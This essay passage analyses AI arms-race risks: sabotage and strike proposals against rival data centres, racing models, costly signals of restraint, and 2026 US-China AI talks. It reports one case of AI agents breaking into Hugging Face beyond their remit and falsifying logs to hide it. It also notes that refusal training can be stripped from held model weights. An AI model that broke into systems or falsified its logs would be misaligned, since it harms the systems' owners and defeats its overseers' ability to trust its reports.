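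Leaders must believe Fearon's argument for it to keep the peace. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, writes that stability depends on what decision-makers expect the technology to do, regardless of what it can actually do. There is a little evidence that such expectations matter. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which players advised the US government after somebody had developed an AGI. Players who thought the AGI would give its owner a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

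### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that major powers will not let a rival reach superintelligence alone. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give a rival dominance, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and that fear of sabotage should deter each power from trying to dominate.

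The nuclear analogy fails on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which it would almost certainly notice. Under MAIM a state has to act before its rival finishes, so it must know roughly how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that either country could know this. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to see, but progress may come from better algorithms, as it did when DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could also come too fast for spies to report it, or happen in one of a dozen labs that nobody was watching closely. The spying might also look like an attempt to steal the technology.

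Even a good intelligence service would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one in 20 large AI projects is a real bid, and analysts flag 90% of real bids and 10% of other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 others, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. These figures are invented, and no country has a record of past cases from which to estimate the real ones.

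MAIM would also give both sides a reason to make the evidence of who is ahead less reliable. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to deter an attack, but a state that expects sabotage as soon as it looks close to superintelligence will want to appear further behind than it is. An AI Frontiers article predicts that states will use disinformation to do this.

Other critics doubt that sabotage would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the proposal within weeks in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their main objections are that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. One of the three restated these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

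The point about hundreds of sites is a convincing argument against trying to destroy a country's whole AI industry. It is a weaker argument against covert sabotage, since corrupting one important training run could require access to only one company. But the sabotage would cause only a limited delay, and the victim would improve its security afterwards. Johnson's advisers made a similar judgement in 1964, when they decided that bombing China's nuclear sites would only delay its bomb.

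MAIM exposes a weakness in the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that people who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. On those assumptions, China would have a strong reason to attack before the United States won the race. Rejecting the assumptions also removes much of the reason for racing.

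### What raises and lowers the risk

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask what would lead a government to attack over AGI, leaving aside whether AGI is technically feasible. They identify four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the version published by RAND. The table lists the conditions that would raise or lower each one.

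| Variable | Attack more likely | Attack less likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected shift in power** | Leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good | AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, so others have time to catch up |
| **Effectiveness of the available attacks** | The rival's project depends on a few vulnerable sites | The rival can carry on elsewhere or rebuild quickly |
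| **Cost of those attacks** | Leaders think they can avoid a general war | Leaders expect heavy retaliation |
| **Whether conflict seems inevitable** | Leaders expect the rival to attack, or make extreme demands, once it is stronger | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

A government is most likely to attack if it is in the middle column on all four counts. A leader who expects China to dominate the world through AGI may still hold back because bombing wouldn't work or would start a nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Burdette and three colleagues, in an article summarised by RAND, discuss six ways AI could lead to war and also judge such wars unlikely.

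They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state that has AGI knows what the technology can do, and AGI may have given it better weapons. A state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly has more to fear, but it has to act on a forecast about a technology nobody has yet built, against an opponent that may already be stronger. If this finding is right, the weaker state has more reason to fear an attack than the stronger one, at least after AGI arrives.

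Information about who is ahead affects some of the four variables more than others. Better tests could show how fast a rival was improving, and better intelligence could show which data centres it relied on. Neither would reveal whether the rival would make extreme demands once it was stronger. Accurate information could make an attack more likely if it showed that the shift in power was real and that one strike would stop it.

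Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that people who convince politicians that AI will transform the world may make those politicians more likely to go to war over it. Keeping governments ignorant is a poor solution because they would then learn of the technology's importance during a crisis. It would be better to tell leaders both what AI may do and how uncertain its military benefits are, an uncertainty that forecasts of AGI tend to leave out.

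The most practical remedy is to make an attack less effective. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against new military uses of AI. The RAND version of Burdette and Demelash's study recommends spreading out, hardening and duplicating data centres.

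Making data centres resilient is almost the opposite of what MAIM's supporters want. They would put data centres in remote places so that a rival could strike them without killing many civilians, which assumes that both sides should stay vulnerable. Vulnerability may discourage a state from racing, but it also tempts a frightened rival to strike. Resilience reduces that temptation, although the rival may suspect that the state is hardening its data centres so that it can race safely. Resilience still seems the less risky choice, because neither side can see the other's progress well. A strike on a hardened and duplicated system achieves little even when the intelligence behind it is correct, so a government has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

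### The 2026 proposal on Chinese data centres

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a national security official under Obama, recommends that officials rehearse scenarios to find out when and how Washington might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

The study's options include military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's warning that missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous" option and "carry the most escalation risk". He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. At an event a week after publication, he said that agencies including the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would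 need to justify such measures.

The headlines made the proposal sound more definite than it was. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that the United States "could" use sabotage if it were behind, whereas TechRadar takes the same passage to mean that Stokes says it should. CNAS makes no judgement on whether AGI will arrive and asks what would follow if it did, though both articles say Stokes treats AGI as inevitable. CNAS also says that China may never make AGI its main goal, and that having AGI would not automatically bring dominance.

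William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centres over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness", because it could start a war between nuclear powers. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would then be entitled to bomb American data centres. The second question is harder to answer because China is behind in late 2026, so an argument for letting the country that is behind strike first gives Beijing a reason to attack long before Washington has one.

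Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. We can't infer much from those strikes about whether bombing could halt a Chinese AGI project, which would have far more sites and a nuclear-armed state defending them.

Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called the talk of strikes "indistinguishable from terrorism" and took it as a sign that containment was turning into fantasies of force. It noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later ran Asia policy in the White House, so the ideas might one day become policy. That concern is reasonable. But the commentary also quoted Stokes as saying that people should work backwards "from the science to the policy implications", and treated this as an admission that he had wanted policy influence all along.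 Stokes was describing how officials once learned about nuclear weapons and suggesting that they study AI the same way. Womack expects the weaker side to make this kind of mistake, reading a hidden plan into an ordinary remark.

An exercise might still be worth holding, since it could show officials that strikes wouldn't work. Announcing it is risky, however, because in Burdette and Demelash's framework, a Chinese leader who reads that Washington should study bombing China has more reason to think conflict is inevitable and to hide how advanced Chinese AI is.

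### What racing teams do when they learn their positions

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a different danger in a 2016 paper: that teams racing to build a powerful AI will neglect safety. Their model shows that learning a rival's position can increase this danger even when no team can attack another.

Each team has a fixed level of ability, drawn at random from a range starting at zero, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that destroys everything of value to every team. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks its rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

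Suppose there are two teams and both teams' abilities are public. To overtake a leader that is ahead by *d* and has chosen safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning would then be worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower stays behind only if *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

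The table shows the average chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| What the teams know | Ability ranges from 0 to 1 | Ability ranges from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Both abilities | 67% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when a small cut in safety would be enough to win. When ability matters more, as in the right-hand column, full knowledge is the most dangerous, because teams that learn they are close together cut safety sharply.

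The result does not hold in every case. If enmity is 0.5 and abilities range from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own ability and 67% when they know both teams' abilities. The chance is lowest, at 50%, when they know neither, but real labs already know how good their own models are. The useful comparison for them is between knowing only their own ability and knowing both, and either can be safer.

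Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later built a model in which the team that performs best doesn't always win. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance greatly improves a team's chance of winning. The teams in their model also choose between safety and performance, and their abilities may be unknown, private or public. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Teams that learn a rival's ability can be more careful if the gap is wide, but they neglect safety to get ahead if it is narrow.

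Whether better knowledge helps depends on what it reveals. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, so precise news of each other's progress would probably make them hurry. The gap between the United States and China is four to eight months. An American lab could treat that as a comfortable lead in an ordinary commercial contest, but it would look small to people who think superintelligence will settle everything.

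The models describe each side's position at a single moment, but preventive war depends on how those positions are changing. A wide and stable gap should calm both sides. A growing gap may let the leader take more care but make the follower desperate, while a closing gap may have the opposite effects. News that the gap is changing could therefore reduce the risk of an accident while increasing the risk of an attack.

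The experiments described earlier also had mixed results. Hiding the rockets made strikes rarer between equally armed players, but hiding information made no clear difference in Quek's bargaining games.

### Ambiguity or speed?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which part of the race is dangerous. In the RAND collection, Kreps argues that the worst period comes before AGI, when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close a rival is or what would provoke that rival. She compares this period to 1945–1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a long wait gives governments more chances to miscalculate, so faster development could be safer if rivals can follow each other's progress. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, which would give rivals a shared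 forecast.

Brundage thinks the speed of the competition is itself the danger. AI is hard to make safe, and companies under pressure cut corners. He notes that companies once held finished models back for months, but now give outside testers only days or weeks with some of them. He acknowledges that better testing methods may explain part of this change. He also thinks the leading labs can't stop a determined state from stealing their models. Such a theft would narrow the leader's advantage and might calm a nervous rival, but it would also give the model to people who might use it recklessly.

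Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that begin in error and Brundage with accidents and misuse, so they are partly discussing different risks. On war, Kreps's argument deals with misperception much better than with the commitment problem. Two governments could run the same simulation and agree that one of them would soon be at the other's mercy, which would give the weaker one a reason to attack.

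Events have also fit Brundage's timetable better than Kreps's. In 2025 Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. That may prove too early, but by late 2026 AI was proving famous open theorems and writing most of the leading labs' code. If development is already this fast, speeding it up to shorten the period of ambiguity would gain little.

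The transparency in Kreps's proposal is still valuable. She assumes that governments and rival companies could see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She concedes that whoever opens up first may lose an advantage if the other side stays secret. The collection's editors wonder whether competition will make this openness less likely.

### How well can outsiders measure a lead?

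Physical signs are the easiest to check. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring how much electricity data centres use. These methods measure the inputs to a lab's research, which are a poor guide to its results. A lab whose algorithms need only a tenth as much computing power to reach the same result can match a rival with ten times as many chips, but an analyst who counted only chips would think it far behind.

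The purpose of the chips is often unclear as well. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Such mistakes would make it harder for Washington to track the inputs to AGI, as CNAS recommends, although CNAS also recommends tracking how well the most capable systems perform.

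Closer inspection would give better evidence, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the RAND collection, point out that it would expose a country's military and economic secrets to inspectors, because civilian and military uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often work in the same way. An inspector who learned enough to judge a lab's lead might also learn enough to help a rival close it. Missiles were different because a satellite photograph could show how many a country had without showing anyone how to build them.

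The United States and China probably don't see each other's AI progress equally well. According to AI Frontiers in 2025, Chinese spies had the easier task, because security at American labs was lax and Chinese labs were much harder to infiltrate. American analysts can download and test the many models that leading Chinese firms publish, but a published model shows only what a lab could do when it finished that model. If this is right, Beijing may have a better idea of the size of the American lead than Washington does, and Washington is more likely to be surprised.

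There may be no clear moment when one side pulls ahead. CNAS divides the future into phases, such as one in which a single state is close to AGI and one in which only one state has it, but warns that AGI might arrive gradually and out of sight. Governments would then not know which phase they were in. A state that planned to attack just before its rival succeeded could strike a project years from success, or wait until the rival was too strong.

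In the worked example, the declining state's decision depended on how far its chance of winning would fall. In AI, that depends largely on how fast each side is improving, which a better estimate of today's gap would not show. An analyst in Beijing could know exactly how many months China was behind and still not know whether the gap would be wider in a year. An analyst who already feared a permanent American lead could also dismiss a reassuring estimate, because it would leave out whatever American labs had not released.

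## How can a stronger party make its restraint believable?

Even if Beijing knew exactly how large the American lead was, it wouldn't know what Washington meant to do with it. A promise not to abuse the lead wouldn't be credible by itself, because Washington could make that promise whether or not it meant to keep it.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals of its restraint. They use *restraint* to mean only that the United States would not threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI had given it a decisive strategic advantage. They call breaking that rule *trampling*. They think it is far from clear that AI could give anyone such an advantage, but a rival might still attack first if it believed AI could.

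### Threats and promises

Most of the theory of costly signals concerns threats, such as a state's threat to fight for an ally. A state that values the ally highly gains more from deterring a challenger than one that would quietly give the ally up, so it will sacrifice more to be believed. It can therefore show that it would fight by making a sacrifice too large to be worthwhile for the other kind of state.

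A stronger party that promises restraint wants to avoid a preventive attack, whether or not it means to keep the promise. If it is planning aggression, it also wants to survive long enough to use its advantage. It therefore gains more from being believed, and will sacrifice at least as much as a restrained party would to convince the weaker side.

Promises also face the commitment problem, whereas a threat to defend an ally usually rests on today's balance of power.

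### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by considering when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president publicly vows to defend an ally and would be humiliated by backing down | A president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
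| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | A government mobilises troops | A government funds a large research programme on models that refuse to help attack other states |
| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever it does | A government keeps nuclear weapons at a base on an ally's soil | A government pays for foreign inspectors to work at its data centres for years |
| **Reducible costs** | Now, but it can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | A government builds bomb shelters, which reduce its losses if it carries out a threat to fight | A government keeps chips in a country it doesn't control and loses them if it breaks a promise of restraint |

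Real signals usually mix these kinds. Mobilising troops costs money at once, but it also improves the chance of winning, which makes the threat easier to carry out. A nuclear base mixes sunk and installment costs. Quek cites a Pentagon figure of $384 million for all the special infrastructure that holds American nuclear weapons at allied airbases, and estimates that keeping 20 warheads at a single base costs about $260 million a year. Counting only the construction would miss most of the cost. But a sender can often stop paying installments, so a promise to pay them may need support from another signal.

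Quek also ran experiments on how believable people find each kind of signal. Sunk costs, tied hands and installments improved credibility only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low, which matters because governments rarely make huge sacrifices to reassure a rival. But the experiments measured what people believe, and people can be convinced by a signal that gives them no good reason for confidence.

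### A worked example

Suppose a state is about to gain a large lead in AI and its rival must decide whether to attack first. The rival doesn't know whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. Avoiding the attack is worth 10 to a restrained state and 60 to an aggressive one, which would also gain 50 by exploiting its lead later.

The leading state could try to prove its good faith by making a sacrifice up front. A restrained state would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid an attack, but an aggressive one would too, so the rival learns nothing. Only an aggressive state would sacrifice 30, so a rival that understood the payoffs should become more worried when it saw a sacrifice that large. Spreading the sacrifice over time also fails, because the state makes each installment whether or not it exploits its lead.

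Now suppose the state deposits 60 with a third party and loses the deposit only if it exploits its lead. A restrained state gives up nothing. An aggressive one would gain a prize of 50 but lose 60, so it does better to keep its promise. Both types would post the stake, so the rival still can't tell them apart, but it can expect either one to show restraint. Patell and Guest prove that, in general, a stake of this kind works only if it is at least as large as the prize.

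In one special case, the offer of a stake does reveal the sender's type. Say the aggressive state expects to lose 15 if it leaves its lead unused, because the rival would catch up and threaten it. If the stake is 70, this state loses 20 on balance by posting it and then exploiting its lead, 15 by posting it and holding back, and only 10 by fighting the preventive war. It would refuse to post the stake and accept war, so only a restrained state would post it. But a rival shouldn't count on this test, because a government that prefers war now to leaving an advantage unused is an extreme type.

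The larger weakness is that the prize may grow after the state posts its stake. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than anyone expected and the prize rises to 500, the aggressive state still gains 440 after forfeiting its stake of 60. A stake that was large enough when the state posted it would then hardly deter it.

### More power and different leaders

Patell and Guest call this the *power-shift problem*. If AI brings a country explosive economic growth, sums that look enormous today could become trivial to that country.

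Public promises by a dominant United States may also lack credibility. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gains by it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant United States might not need those dealings. Patell and Guest expect that it would still lose something by breaking its promise, because ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than peacefully growing richer than everyone else. They doubt that this loss would be enough to make the promise credible.

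The *type-shift problem* is that a government's aims may change before it gains the lead, or because it has gained it. No official has ever held the kind of power a decisive strategic advantage would give them, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how they would use it.

Suppose a signal completely convinced Beijing that the present American government was restrained. Suppose also that a preventive war would do China 10 units of harm and domination by the United States would do it 200. China would still do better to attack if it saw more than a 5% chance that American aims would turn hostile before the United States gained its lead. That threshold is the harm from war divided by the harm from domination, so it falls as domination looks worse to China.

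A stake in restraint has an advantage over evidence of good character because it gives any government, including a new one, a reason to hold back. But the stake has to be large enough to deter the most ambitious leader who might take office.

### Taking the option away

A government could avoid both problems by making trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee*. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when an American general orders it.

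Developers can't yet reliably block prohibited uses of a model or keep dangerous abilities out of it. Users often get models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and dangerous abilities tend to appear as a by-product of general progress, so engineers would have to find and suppress them deliberately.

Even if a stronger party guarantees that its AI model will refuse to design weapons, the model might still make a scientific discovery that human engineers could use to build one. Preventing this would mean keeping AI out of much useful research.

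AI systems also help to build their successors, so each model would have to refuse to help create any new one that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that any technique that could make a guarantee carry over in this way would also make a faulty system harder to correct, and could lock in a mistake or a tyrant's wishes as well as respect for sovereignty.

### What the United States could do now

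Since no single measure is likely to be enough, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker ones.

Regular diplomacy would give rivals some evidence of American aims and let American officials find out whether rivals believed their assurances. It could also draw attention to uses of AI that benefit both sides, such as curing diseases. A state can give private assurances it doesn't mean, but repeating them over the years gives rivals a chance to notice when the tone changes.

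American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could then monitor any use of models without this rule and allow very few people to use them. Chips might also enforce limits on what a model can do, though that technology may take several years to develop.

Other measures concern who can start a war. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Presidents have often used limited force without congressional approval, so Congress could insist on being consulted before any attack. The wording of such a law would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived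 weapons might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

The rules on covert action leave another gap. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances may tell only eight senior members of Congress. Patell and Guest propose narrowing such exceptions and stopping the Pentagon from restricting reports on its most secret AI-derived weapons to a handful of people.

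A determined president with a friendly Congress could undo most of these measures. They would still give a rival some early warning, because a government that wanted to break a public rule might have to repeal it first. They could also backfire if new rules for AI-derived weapons persuaded Beijing that such weapons were about to appear. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh that risk, since a government might adopt the same rules for much less powerful weapons.

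### Putting more at risk

A stronger party could, in principle, put much more at risk. Under one proposal, the United States would keep many AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States abused its power over a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Chips make a better deposit than money. If the host returned money on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to act. But a government could leave chips abroad indefinitely, because they would still be doing useful work. It might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at once.

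Patell and Guest also suggest two ways to deal with the growing prize. The United States could add to its stake as its economy grew, or pledge things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. In the worked example, if the stake and the prize both grew tenfold, the stake would be 600 and the prize 500, so the stake would still deter.

Two other proposals would build the promise into machines. *Active shields* are weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. *Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy some of a country's own assets if it struck first, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

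Both schemes depend on a machine detecting aggression, and each side would have reason to deceive it. An owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock its shields, while an enemy might fake an American first strike to shut down American data centres. A simpler rule would be harder to fool, such as one that switches a missile off when it enters a particular country's airspace. Active shields would also have to make up much of the arsenal, because a rival would still fear the ordinary weapons.

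Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to any of this today.

### When weaker assurance is enough

These demands look impossible partly because they are based on the worst case, in which a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Real governments are much less certain of this.

In the earlier example, China would hold back if it saw no more than a 5% chance of domination. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then dominate China. Multiplying the three gives 6%, which is just high enough to make an attack worthwhile. A signal that lowered the last estimate from 40% to 30% would bring the total down to 4.5%. That would prevent the war, even though the United States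 would be far from proving its good faith.

The promise may not have to last forever either. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up within a few years, they only need to trust it until then.

This is a good argument for weak signals, but it becomes less reassuring as AI advances. If the first two figures rose to 60% and 70%, the chance that the United States would trample China would have to fall below 12% to keep the total under 5%. Signals that are enough in 2026 may therefore not be enough a few years later, even if American intentions haven't changed.

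### The dialogue and the incident channel of 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American negotiators proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

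Trump and Xi then agreed at their Washington summit to continue the dialogue, with another session by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Taking part in the dialogue is very weak evidence of restraint. Either government could abandon it and suffer only some embarrassment. A government that planned to exploit a lead in AI would also be glad to attend, since it might learn how its rival thinks.

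The channel is best understood as a confidence-building measure, a modest step that reduces accidents and misunderstandings without limiting what either side may build. It could address a danger that the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If AI agents accidentally broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack.

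VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If American agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company in a similar way, a call from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating in error. But a government that had ordered the break-in would also call it an accident. Washington would need to offer evidence that Chinese engineers could check, and that evidence would be harder to trust if the agents could have falsified the logs.

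A party that fails to report an incident loses nothing unless the other side finds out, in which case it loses some trust. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the reporting channel can't remain a verbal promise. It calls for the US and Chinese governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that doesn't.

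Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. Assigning staff would make the channel far more useful in an accident, but it wouldn't prove good intentions, because both a restrained and an aggressive government would pay this installment cost. As late as 10 November, Bessent didn't say in his prepared remarks on the dialogue whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

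Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked about AI. The officials' dialogue was separate, and udn reported that the two governments had set its next session for the 27th.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Chinese officials have reason to give these rules more weight than the friendly statements, because American companies lose business under them. The rules are good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a decisive lead, since a government worried only about its own safety might adopt the same rules.

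### The understanding on human control

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reported that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks.

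China's public account was vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

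Either side could break this promise with almost no consequences, because the other could not point to a specific sentence it had violated. Bessent's public remarks constrain the US government a little, since critics could quote them against it. The Chinese government has said less in public, so breaking the promise would do it less harm.

Keeping the promise could lose a war, since an army that waited for human approval might be beaten by an enemy that didn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents, and warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Both governments can therefore make the promise sincerely in peacetime and still expect the other to abandon it in a crisis.

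The understanding still has some value. Neither government wants weapons that act without its permission, and an agreement that suits both sides needs less enforcement. The understanding also goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details and had previously insisted that regulation would help China win the race. A Chinese official could welcome the change but also conclude that a policy that changed so quickly might change back, which is a small-scale example of the type-shift problem.

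### What verification would have to show

To rely on a foreclosure guarantee, a rival would need to confirm that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't help trample it, and that no other powerful systems exist. Patell and Guest think both are very hard to verify.

Testing a known system isn't enough, because anyone who holds its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, can easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would also have to show that nobody had altered the model after the test. To rule out unknown systems, they would need to track much of the country's computing power and look for secret data centres. Such searches would expose the kind of secrets that Vaynman and Volpe warned about.

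Human control of weapons would be just as hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval could act alone the next day after a software change. Even a record of human approval wouldn't show whether the officer had weighed the decision or just accepted the machine's recommendation.

Stakes depend on verification too. In the worked example, a stake of 60 deters an aggressive state from taking a prize of 50 only if the state expects to be caught. If it sees a 70% chance that the holder of the stake will detect a violation, it expects to lose only 42, so it does better to cheat. To deter it, the chance of detection has to be at least five in six. Anyone would notice an invasion, but a state might sabotage a power grid or manipulate an election without leaving clear proof. Stakes are therefore better at preventing open attacks than covert ones.

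Some smaller steps are possible without solving these problems. Bessent expects the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That would help each side understand the other's test results, though it would reveal nothing about models the other had kept secret.

### Does reassurance concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve the United States itself, because even a war that it won would be extremely costly. This is their reply to Americans who would object to giving a rival any reassurance. The United States would give up only the ability to destroy its rivals as independent states. They add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to maximize its chance of winning a nuclear war.

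A stronger country's promise of restraint is convincing as long as it rules out only unprovoked attacks. The country may want to threaten a rival's survival to deter it from attacking an ally, and a blanket promise would weaken that threat. Promising to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression avoids much of this problem, though the two sides would probably disagree about what counts as aggression.

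Patell and Guest also acknowledge that once the United States could make binding promises about its AI, rivals might press it for more of them. Respect for sovereignty is a reasonable thing to ask for, but a rival that had won one promise by hinting at a preventive attack might try the same method to make the United States abandon an ally.

A U.S. promise never to threaten China's survival may concede too little to reassure Beijing, because the United States could keep it and still use a lead in AI to dictate terms on trade or Taiwan. A Chinese leader who cares about Taiwan nearly as much as about survival would still have a strong reason to stop the United States from gaining that lead. To reassure such a leader, Washington would also have to promise not to use its lead to dictate terms on Taiwan. Many Americans who could accept the first promise would reject the second because it would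 be a real concession.

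## How do labs and governments read a lab's safety commitments?

Labs also promise restraint, and their rivals have the same trouble believing them. Labs' fears of each other are unusually well documented because a lawsuit between OpenAI's founders made years of private emails public.

### The fear that helped create OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit.

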